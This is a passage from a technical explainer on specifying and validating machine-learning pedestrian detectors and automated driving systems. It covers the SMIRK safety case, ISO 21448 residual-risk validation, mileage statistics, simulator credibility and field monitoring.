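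- When choosing a type of model, it prefers one suited to the constraint, for example one that estimates distance and can therefore work out height.
- After training, it verifies the network against the constraint.
- On the road, a simple program checks each detection and rejects any that violates the constraint.

Salay and Czarnecki (2019) returned to the idea in *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications*. Constraints like the height limit only catch false detections, which is their main weakness for pedestrian detection. If the network misses a pedestrian, there is no detection to check.

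Constraints that relate several inputs can catch some misses. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) presents Nomos, a language for writing them. A Nomos specification has a precondition on the inputs, code that runs the model one or more times, and a postcondition on the results. The *k* is the number of input–output pairs that the property compares. For the crossing car, the precondition could be that two images differ only in that one is slightly darker, and the postcondition could be that the detector finds the same people in both. This test doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, but a network that overlooks the wheelchair user in both images passes it.

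### Requirements based on human sight

Somebody still has to decide how much darker the second image may be. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit by experiment: if a change to an image does not impair people, it should not impair the model. They tested this on recognising cars, as follows:

1. They chose the changes. Using a checklist of hazards in computer vision, they judged 45 of 50 standard image transformations relevant to safety and narrowed these down to eight, including frost, blur, contrast and brightness.
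2. They measured how much each change degrades an image to the human eye, on a scale from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1.
3. They recruited about 2,000 participants online. Each image appeared for 0.2 seconds, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". For the main set of photographs, this gave 80,000 answers, half of them for unaltered images.
4. They found the amount of change at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant margin. For frost, accuracy held up to 0.84.

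Each threshold goes into one of two requirements. Under *correctness preservation*, the model must be at least as accurate on images changed within the human range as on the originals. Under *prediction preservation*, the model must keep its original answer, right or wrong, as reliably across the whole human range as it does on barely altered images. Checking prediction preservation doesn't require correct labels.

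Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Frost lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, from 99.57% to 99.07%, which more than doubled its error rate. On a set of small, blurry images, changes in contrast reduced another model's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%. A third model ranked second out of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for keeping its answers the same. None of the models had training data that covered the human range. Hu and colleagues suggest that such training might close the gap, but they did not test this.

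The requirements are relative, which is a serious limit because a model can meet them with low accuracy. In the paper's example, a model recognises one image in three both before and after a change in brightness, and so satisfies correctness preservation. A team would have to add a minimum accuracy. It would also need new experiments for pedestrians, since the thresholds hold only for the same task and the same kind of images. These experiments are practical, because the 5,000 glimpses of altered images for each transformation take about 17 minutes to view.

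The human standard is also modest. Online participants see a picture for a fifth of a second, while a careful driver can keep looking and slow down if unsure. People also see badly in the dark, so the requirement would not cover a pedestrian whom no participant could make out, even if the car had an infrared camera that could detect them easily.

### Coverage of the ODD as a data requirement

None of these methods ensures that the training data covers enough kinds of people and conditions. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes a common remedy, which is to specify the training data and its coverage as a partial substitute for a design specification. The operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions to cover.

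The list grows quickly. Suppose the crossing car's team distinguishes four kinds of light, three of weather, five distances, six types of pedestrian and four levels of occlusion. That makes 1,440 combinations, or 144,000 images at 100 per combination. Some combinations will rarely occur while the cameras are recording. An interviewee in Habibullah and colleagues' study said that even images containing animals were hard to collect, and that his team needed a way to search recordings for them.

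A data set can meet a requirement for 5,000 images without being varied enough, for example if every image shows the same child in the same coat. Another interviewee asked how anyone could define coverage for "pedestrian children", whether by the child's size in the image, the surroundings, or something else. Heyn and colleagues found that companies lacked common metrics for variation, which made it hard to tell suppliers what data they wanted.

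Some teams look for conditions in which the model performs badly or its estimated uncertainty is high, such as snow or night, and collect more images of those conditions. This uses the budget well, but it may miss a type of pedestrian that is absent from the test data and that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

### SMIRK, a complete example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) publishes a full safety case for a trained pedestrian detector, along with its code and data. The detector is part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than 4 seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects detections that look unlike the training data, and a few rules, which are a partial specification applied while driving, reject impossible ones,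 such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements for the trained component, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends in an argument supported by evidence, and together they produce 34 items, such as requirements, datasets and test reports.

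The ODD was deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The top-level requirement was to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into two requirements. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The team treated needless braking as a hazard in its own right because the driver has almost no chance to counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses.

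From this, the team derived numerical limits. The table lists the main limits and the results on the final verification data, which consisted of 208,884 simulated images that the developers had not used.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
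| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row looks low compared with the second because Borg and colleagues divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The detector also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. It had to process ten images a second, which it did easily.

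Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement, but their conclusion about repeated misses depends on the 3% limit in their results. The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences. The system exceeds that limit with the safety cage, and without the cage it stays within the limit but makes too many false detections, so neither version meets the whole written specification on the verification data.

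The detailed results show that the cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and that 2,546 of them involved one simulated figure, a male construction worker. The training images contained only three figures, in casual or business clothes, so the cage may have treated his work clothes as an anomaly. If he appears in as many close images as the simulated child, the system missed him in about 8% of them, above the 7% limit that it meets on average. The specification's requirements conflict here, because the component must reject input that does not resemble the training data but must also recognise pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

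The tests of the whole system went better. The team chose 25 of 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, angle and speed, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided 23 collisions, including all four with the construction worker. In one of the two crashes, the car was travelling at 58 km/h and hardly slowed when the pedestrian ran towards it from 20 metres away. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids.

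Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they acknowledge its limits. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenes barely vary. Nothing appears in them unless a script puts it there, so the low rate of false detections is little evidence of how SMIRK would handle posters or lamp posts. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature. The requirements cover only upright people, not anyone sitting or lying on the road, and the simulator's pedestrians did not include a wheelchair user. Still, the case is unusually useful because its requirements, data split and results are all public, and a reader needs all three to find the conflict over the construction worker.

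### Where the numbers come from

Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it worked in their simulator. They did not calculate it from an acceptable number of deaths. Carmakers want a firmer basis for such figures but struggle to get one. One interviewee in Habibullah and colleagues' study described starting from a goal, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, and dividing it among the parts of the system. Others said they could roughly work out the accuracy a function needs, but not how precise the annotations must then be.

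Another interviewee rejected the usual order because it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements" at the start. His team would begin with rough requirements and learn from road tests how it wanted the car to behave. This is realistic, and it resembles the loop in ISO 21448 that leads developers back to their specification. However, a limit found by testing may describe what the detector can already do instead of what pedestrians need. A team can guard against this by setting the limits on harm before it sees the results.

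The interviews took place in one country between December 2021 and April 2022 and concerned systems with a distinct perception component. Some developers are now moving away from that design.

### End-to-end driving models

NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes a shift to *end-to-end driving*, in which one model takes in sensor data and produces the vehicle's trajectory. Older systems have separate components for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path. NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for automated driving, argues that using one model avoids overcomplicated pipelines and copes better with real-world situations.

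Such a model may have no output that means "pedestrian at 40 metres", so SMIRK's limits on missed pedestrians could not be applied to it. A good trajectory does not prove that the model detected a pedestrian, since the car may have stopped at the crossing because the car in front did. Salay and colleagues' advice to confine machine learning to individual components would rule out this design. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) leaves the design out of its survey, partly because people can see what each component of a modular system is responsible for.

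Developers can train an end-to-end model to output the objects around the vehicle as well as a trajectory, and then set requirements for how it detects those objects. But the trajectory doesn't have to depend on the detected objects, so the model might correctly detect a pedestrian and still output a trajectory that doesn't avoid them. Ellis and colleagues mention that interpretability techniques, which examine a network's inner workings, may make it possible to break an end-to-end network into sub-components.

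A more direct approach is to set requirements for the whole vehicle, such as "stop before the crossing if a person intends to cross". Testers can check this without knowing how the model works, and it is closer to what people want than a detection rate. *UniSTPA* (2025) offers a hazard analysis for end-to-end driving, based on a method that looks for unsafe control actions. In the crossing example, one such action would be failing to brake as someone steps out, which analysts can identify without dividing the model into parts.

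Vehicle-level requirements have three main drawbacks. Engineers have to define words such as "intends" again. A failed test does not show whether the model failed to detect the person or misjudged them, so engineers have less idea what to fix. And since retraining can change any part of the model's behaviour, they may have to repeat the tests for every new version. The amount of driving needed to demonstrate a low crash rate is also a problem, discussed in the next section.

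The other main proposal is to add a separate checker with hand-written rules. The model outputs a trajectory, and the checker compares it with limits such as the safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). If the trajectory breaks a limit, the car brakes or follows a simpler backup plan. The control loop in UniSTPA includes a safety monitor and a safety response. NVIDIA advocates combining generative AI with guardrails and good estimates of uncertainty. Halos, the safety system it announced in March 2025, has an "algorithmic safety layer".

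A checker also suits ISO 26262. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) discusses *ASIL decomposition*, which lets engineers divide a strict safety requirement between redundant, sufficiently independent elements, each of which may then have a lower ASIL. One permitted split of an ASIL D requirement leaves one element at D and the other at QM. In principle, engineers could assign D to the checker and QM to the model.

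This works only if the checker can prevent the harm by itself, which requires detecting where people are. If it relies on the model for this, it is subject to the model's mistakes. If it has its own trained detector, the team again has to write requirements for detecting pedestrians. A checker that uses lidar and simple geometry avoids both problems but, like the programmed object detector in the previous section, protects only people already in the car's path.

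False alarms are another drawback. A checker that examines ten trajectories a second and wrongly rejects one in a million would intervene needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving, or about 720 times a day across 1,000 cars that each drive 20 hours a day. Many of these interventions would be sudden braking in traffic, the hazard that SMIRK's safety cage was meant to prevent. Looser limits would cause fewer false alarms but let through a larger number of dangerous trajectories.

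A checker with its own simple sensing is probably worth these drawbacks as protection against collisions with objects in the car's path. When a requirement calls for courteous driving or anticipation, an end-to-end model has to meet it without help from a checker, and the evidence that it does has to come from how the whole car drives.

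## How is a system validated when its specification is incomplete?

ISO 21448 has developers validate a car by estimating how much risk remains, including risk from situations nobody has thought of, and arguing that this risk is acceptable. Checking the car against its specification is not enough, because the specification may omit a situation that causes harm.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. The table applies this classification to the crossing car.

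| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a woman waits at the kerb in daylight, and the car stops. | Area 2: a person in a dark coat crosses at dusk, and the team knows that the detector often misses such people. |
| Unknown | Area 4: a man carries a mattress across. Nobody considered this, but the car stops. | Area 3: a child crosses in a carnival costume. Nobody considered this, and the detector takes the child for a bollard. |

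If a test reveals the problem with the costume, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. A successful repair then moves it to area 1.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the aim as minimising the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. But *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the number of scenarios in an area does not measure risk. Fixing the dark-coat scenario, which occurs every winter evening, may prevent more harm than fixing fifty rare scenarios. ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no metric for the size of the hazardous set.

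Under Clause 10, developers evaluate known hazardous scenarios by estimating how probable they are. In the dark-coat example, they need to know how often people in dark clothes cross at dusk, how often the detector misses them and how often a collision follows. Multiplying average rates can be misleading because the factors may be linked. Suppose it rains during 10% of crossings, and pedestrians run across without looking in 2% of all crossings. Multiplying these figures suggests that both happen in 0.2% of crossings. But if pedestrians run across without looking in 8% of crossings when it rains, the true figure is 0.8%, four times as high. The standard requires developers to allow for such dependence when a safety argument relies on a scenario being rare.

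Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios. Developers cannot estimate these one by one, so they have to sample driving, on the road or in simulation, and draw a statistical conclusion from how often something goes wrong.

### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

ISO defines an acceptance criterion as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". It might be one accident per given number of kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. It can also be a comparison, such as accepting a lane-keeping error if it pushes the car sideways no harder than a gust of wind that drivers are known to handle. A validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a set number of hours. One criterion may need several targets.

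Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the steps from one to the other for an automatic emergency brake, using an example from the standard's annexes:

1. The team identifies a hazardous behaviour. Here the car brakes for no reason, and the driver behind may run into it.
2. The team chooses a benchmark, which in this case is the rate of rear-end collisions that human drivers cause.
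3. The team divides the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of these collisions. This gives the average distance between collisions, which the team can make stricter with a safety factor.
4. The team works out how far test cars must drive without braking needlessly.

ISO allows several rationales for the benchmark, and they can lead to different values for the same brake. A team may argue that the system prevents more harm than it causes, that it is at least as good as an established system, or that reducing the risk further would not be reasonably practicable.

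The fourth step is stricter than necessary because most needless braking doesn't cause a collision. Developers can correct for this by dividing the accepted rate of harm by the probability that the behaviour leads to harm. Suppose they accept one injury per 100 million kilometres from the crossing car driving past a waiting pedestrian. They estimate that the pedestrian steps out in one case in ten, that a collision is then unavoidable in one case in five, and that half of these collisions injure someone. One drive-past in 100 therefore causes an injury, so the car may drive past a waiting pedestrian once per million kilometres. This makes the test 100 times shorter. But if pedestrians step out in three cases in ten, the car could pass the test while causing three times the accepted number of injuries.

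Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that acceptance criteria refer to harm by definition, but that ISO 21448 also applies them to hazardous behaviour, a term that neither standard defines. This matters in the crossing example, where the same numerical limit differs in strictness by a factor of 100 depending on whether it applies to injuries or drive-pasts. Putze and colleagues suggest defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and defining a hazard by its potential for harm alone.

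### How far must a car drive without a death?

Suppose the acceptance criterion is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the death rate in American traffic. If a car causes deaths at a constant rate *r*, the probability that it causes none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). Developers who want 95% confidence choose *n* so that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

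*n = −ln(1 − 0.95) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles*

At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering in October 2025, this would take over two and a half years.

The test is also hard to pass. A car that causes half as many deaths as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing the distance without a death. Even a car ten times as safe as the limit fails about once in four attempts. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a team whose car fails cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because this would raise the chance of approving a car that is too dangerous. The team can decide in advance to allow one death, but it must then drive about 435 million miles.

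Validating driver assistance takes much less test driving. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can usually correct it. About 3,000 hours without a failure would be enough to show that it meets this limit. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested that a similar amount of test driving "seems appropriate" for Level 3. By the calculation above, that amount would be too little to show that a Level 3 car meets a limit on deaths.

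The formula relies on three assumptions:

- The test driving has to be representative of later use. A car tested in summer may face its first icy crossing after release.
- The events have to be independent and occur at a constant rate. A flaw in shared software can instead affect many cars at once, as when seven Waymo cars entered the same closed freeway lanes on one day.
- The software has to stay the same, because miles driven by an old version are not a direct sample of how a new one behaves.

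### Can mileage represent the road?

Poddey and colleagues object mainly to the first assumption. Developers can show that test routes are representative only if they know which features of the road affect their car. Two routes may have the same traffic, weather and speed limits but differ in how their metal fences reflect radar. Developers learn nothing about the second route's fences by driving more miles on the first. Poddey and colleagues therefore reject any fixed mileage as sufficient proof of safety, although they accept statistics as one part of the evidence.

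Large driverless fleets partly answer this objection. Their cars carry real passengers on the streets they serve, so the company doesn't have to show that a test route resembles the service. They also drive enough miles to compare their rates of less severe events with those of human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on the same streets, and a fleet has five in 20 million miles. At the human rate, the fleet would be expected to have 20, and the probability of five or fewer would be about 1 in 14,000. At two million miles a week, a company could collect this evidence in ten weeks. Over the same distance, the limit above allows only 0.2 deaths, so an absence of deaths would be very weak evidence that the fleet meets it.

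The human benchmark has to cover the same kind of driving as the fleet. Comparing a fleet that avoids freeways and snow with all human driving is unfair. Reporting can bias the result in the other direction, against the fleet, because people often don't report minor crashes, while a robotaxi's sensors record them. Even a fair comparison covers only the streets, seasons and software versions in the data, so a company that expands to a new city has to argue again that the results carry over.

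Crash counts can also fail to reveal a gap in the specification. The first Waymo cars known to have driven past stopped school buses hit nobody, so a crash comparison would have counted those trips as safe. A good crash record over many miles is strong evidence that a fleet causes little harm overall, but much weaker evidence that the cars do what people want in a particular rare situation.

### What can scenario coverage mean?

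Developers can examine rare situations more efficiently by constructing them. In scenario-based testing, they choose a situation, vary its details and see when the car fails. For the child hidden behind a bus, they might vary the child's speed, the distance at which the child comes into view, the car's speed, the light and the grip of the road. Ten values for each give 100,000 combinations, which developers can feasibly test in simulation but not on a test track.

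ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), provides a framework for this kind of evaluation, but it applies to limited-access highways and so does not cover the crossing. It includes annexes on varying scenarios at random within constraints to find unknown critical ones, and on whether a team has enough traffic data to set realistic ranges.

These ranges need real data, preferably from ordinary customers. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann are developing a way to collect it without transmitting whole recordings. Their method divides a drive into simple actions, such as "follows lane" or "slows down", and describes each by a short equation. Engineers can turn the result back into a simulated scenario. Reichenbächer and colleagues have not yet settled on a way to represent how all these details vary together, which developers need to estimate how probable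 a scenario is.

Coverage is then the percentage of the team's listed combinations that it has tested. The team can run all 100,000 and reach full coverage even if none includes a child on a scooter. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes two sources of unknown scenarios. One is an unknown combination of known factors, such as low sun, a wet road and a white van, which a systematic or random search can find. The other is a factor nobody has listed, such as the scooter, and varying the listed factors will never produce it.

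In an open context, a team can estimate how often it still meets new scenarios, even though it can't calculate what share of all possible scenarios it has covered. Suppose its cars drive 100,000 kilometres and meet no crossing outside the team's list of scenario types. The team can then be 95% confident, by the same formula as before, that crossings of a new type occur less than about three times per 100,000 kilometres. This is a useful measure of coverage, but it depends on the same assumptions about representative driving and on someone recognising new scenarios.

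### Is the simulator credible?

A simulated crash test is evidence only if the simulator reproduces real road conditions closely enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend in *TIGARS* that developers justify the role of each simulation and establish confidence in both the modelled behaviour and the software that runs it. If developers have to change the car's software to make it work in a simulator, they also need to show that the changes do not invalidate the results.

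In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on ISO/PAS 34506, the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving. An assessor can use the scheme to examine how well a simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how a company uses it. The way a company uses a simulator matters because one that is accurate for dry motorways may be inaccurate for wet crossings. Manufacturers can use the scheme to support evidence for approval under the new UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. Wayve, a British developer of automated driving that contributed to the document, hopes it will be extended to the latest simulation methods.

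A team that simulates the crossing in heavy rain can compare the simulated camera images with real ones and check whether the detector finds pedestrians at the same distances in both. If it finds them at 25 metres in real images and at 40 in simulated ones, the simulator overstates the detector's range. This check doesn't cover how pedestrians behave, so the team also has to compare when simulated and real pedestrians step out and how fast they walk. A type of pedestrian that nobody has modelled will still be missing from the simulation after both comparisons.

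Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing test driving, including simulated fleets and scenario-based testing. They concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads, and that simulated fleets were among the approaches with the most missing steps. They call their ratings of the approaches subjective. The supplier Continental funded the work.

### Breaking the target down to components

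Another way to reduce test driving is to test the parts separately and calculate from the results how the whole car will perform. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW did this for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper uses the term "approval trap" for building the car first and then trying to prove its safety by road testing alone. It says that, for automation at Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk limit down into limits for components but "stays vague" on how to do it.

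The framework begins with scenarios in which the vehicle could cause harm. Engineers design a system with redundant parts, collect data on how often each part fails and how often each scenario occurs, and combine the results in a stochastic simulation. The simulation generates many random variations of each scenario and random component errors, then estimates the resulting risk. A sensitivity analysis identifies which uncertain quantities affect the estimate most, showing engineers where more data would help.

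A simplified example in the paper has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the small sample, the paper estimates their failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake only if two or more sensors miss the same person. If their failures are independent, the probability is about

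*(1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3) / 1,002² ≈ 0.000011*

or one in 91,000. Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so knowing the design reduces the data by a factor of 100.

The reduction in testing depends on the camera and lidar failing independently. Suppose that spray from a lorry blinds both sensors in one encounter in 10,000. The car then fails at least nine times as often as the calculation predicts, but a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case. To show from data alone that joint failures occur less than once in 100,000 encounters, the team would need about 300,000 encounters without one, which is more than the black-box test that the calculation was meant to avoid.

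Poddey and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, noting that demonstrating independence can be harder than driving the original mileage. Bloomfield and colleagues also advise against assuming independence. Engineers can try to provoke joint failures instead of waiting for them, for example by spraying water at all three sensors on a test track, and statistical models can allow for correlated errors once the team has measured them. These methods make the approach credible for a slow motorway queue, where the list of common causes is fairly short, but less so in a town, where the list is longer and harder to complete.

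The breakdown also applies only to scenarios that someone has identified. If the engineers never considered the child in the costume, no component has a target for detecting that child.

### Which gaps can each kind of evidence reveal?

Poddey and colleagues divide the possible solutions into 11 regions according to whether the car behaves as its developers expect, whether the result is valid (free of unacceptable loss), and whether an assumption monitor covers any difference from what the developers expected. Regions 1 to 6 describe what can happen on the road.

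| Region | Expected? | Valid? | Monitored? | At the crossing | What can reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | The car stops for a person at the kerb, as designed. | There is no problem to reveal. |
| 2 | Yes | No | Not needed | The car drives past people at the kerb, as designed. | Reviews, tests and simulations based on the developers' model |
| 3 | No | Yes, by chance | Yes | People step out unexpectedly, but the car happens to be going slowly. | The monitor, before anyone is hurt |
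| 4 | No | No | Yes | People step out unexpectedly, and the car often brakes late. | The monitor, possibly from minor incidents |
| 5 | No | No | No | The car hits a type of pedestrian that nobody considered. | Observation on real roads, possibly only after serious harm |
| 6 | No | Yes, by chance | No | The car slows beside buses only because of a speed limit in its map. | Observation on real roads, if someone notices the reason |

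The other five regions contain options the car never reaches in operation, such as a valid way of driving the designers chose not to use.

Simulation is most useful in region 2 and for checking whether the car's planned responses to a monitor's warning work. Developers cannot rely on it for regions 5 and 6, because they may have left the decisive factor out of the simulator too. The misleading arguments described earlier arise in region 6.

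Road testing can reach regions 5 and 6, but rare events may not occur during the test. Developers therefore need to turn as much of these regions as possible into regions 3 and 4 by adding monitors. Poddey and colleagues note that there is no unified theory for combining different kinds of evidence, so developers still have to judge, for example, whether a million simulated stops make up for limited testing on real roads.

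### A monitor for the crossing

Suppose the crossing car's software assumes that people who are about to cross face the road. The developers expect this to mislead the car about no more than one in 1,000 of the people who step onto a crossing. A monitor could check the assumption as follows:

1. Whenever someone steps onto a marked crossing near a car, the car looks up how it classified that person one second earlier.
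2. If the classification was "not about to cross", the car saves a few seconds of sensor data. It does this even if it was standing still and nobody was in danger.
3. The company counts these events across the fleet. If its cars see 5,000 people step out each week, it expects at most about five events.
4. The company investigates if there are 12 or more in a week.

If the assumption holds and the events are independent, random variation causes a false alarm about once every three and a half years. If the true rate is three in 1,000, the monitor has an 82% chance of raising the alarm in the first week and a 97% chance within two weeks. The company therefore doesn't have to wait for a collision to learn about people who step out while looking at their phones.

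The monitor works because it uses what people did, regardless of which way they were facing. It would miss anyone the car never detected. To cover that case, the company could also log every lidar track that moves across a crossing when the camera detects no matching pedestrian.

Before release, the developers have to decide what happens after an alarm. Poddey and colleagues distinguish recovery, which restores normal operation, from degradation, which limits what the system does to prevent harm. Here, the company might limit its cars to 30 km/h near crossings. With the brakes and reaction time used earlier, they could stop in 8.5 metres instead of 19. The limit would stay until the company had corrected the software and shown that the correction works.

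Poddey and colleagues also recommend monitoring constraints, such as "never enter a crossing while someone is on it". If an assumption is false, the car may still avoid harm because it enforces the constraint.

### Duties after release

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires developers to define a field monitoring process before release and run it while customers use the function. They may have to reconsider the risk if they discover a new hazard, insufficiency or triggering condition, or if the environment or traffic law no longer matches their assumptions. For the crossing car, a new law that gives electric scooters priority at crossings could invalidate part of the original argument even though the car had not changed.

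At higher levels of automation, the vehicle may need to record data for this purpose. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, useful triggers for recording include an emergency reaction by the system, an unexpected takeover by the driver and a transition to a minimal risk condition. Each of these requires the system or the driver to detect a problem. A car that drives past a person at the kerb without reacting may trigger none of them, so the developer also needs monitors tied to particular assumptions.

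### Unfamiliar inputs

A car can also check whether its sensor data resembles its training data. SMIRK's safety cage does this for detected pedestrians, but it rejected many correct detections of the construction worker.

An unfamiliar image is therefore better treated as a reason for caution than as proof of an error. The crossing car could keep the detection, slow down and save the image for an engineer to examine. But it can't slow down for every unfamiliar frame. If a check flags one frame in 10,000 and the car processes ten frames a second, flags will come about every 17 minutes. Requiring several flags in a row before the car slows down reduces the interruptions but delays the response.

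Such checks help developers find factors missing from their list, such as the carnival costume, but they help much less when the car misinterprets a scene that looks ordinary. For example, a crossing with four people chatting at the kerb may closely resemble hundreds of training images, but the car can still incorrectly predict whether one of them is about to step out.

### Validation after retraining

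A detector retrained on images of costumes may recognise the child in the costume but perform worse than before on people with umbrellas, so passing a test with costumes is not enough to validate it.

The developer also cannot restart the mileage count after each update. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and gets new software every month, each version covers about 9 million miles. Even with no deaths, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 34 per 100 million miles, roughly 30 times the limit used earlier. Pooling miles across versions gives a tighter figure, but only if the developer can argue that the changes between them did not increase the risk.

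That argument has to rest mainly on other evidence. The developer can rerun every scenario that an earlier version once failed, together with a broad sample of those it passed, and examine each case in which the old and new versions behave differently. It can also run the new version in the background on cars that the old version is driving, and compare their decisions without exposing anyone to the new one. This comparison is limited because people at the crossing react to what the old version does. If the new version would have braked earlier, nobody knows whether the pedestrian would have stepped out. The developer can find out only by letting the new version drive a few cars, with the monitors running, before updating the rest of the fleet.

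The monitors also need checking after retraining. If the retrained software no longer uses the direction a person faces, a monitor designed around that assumption may raise no alarm while the new version relies on something else, such as walking speed. Each retraining can introduce undocumented assumptions, and the developer has to look for them again before deciding which old evidence still applies.
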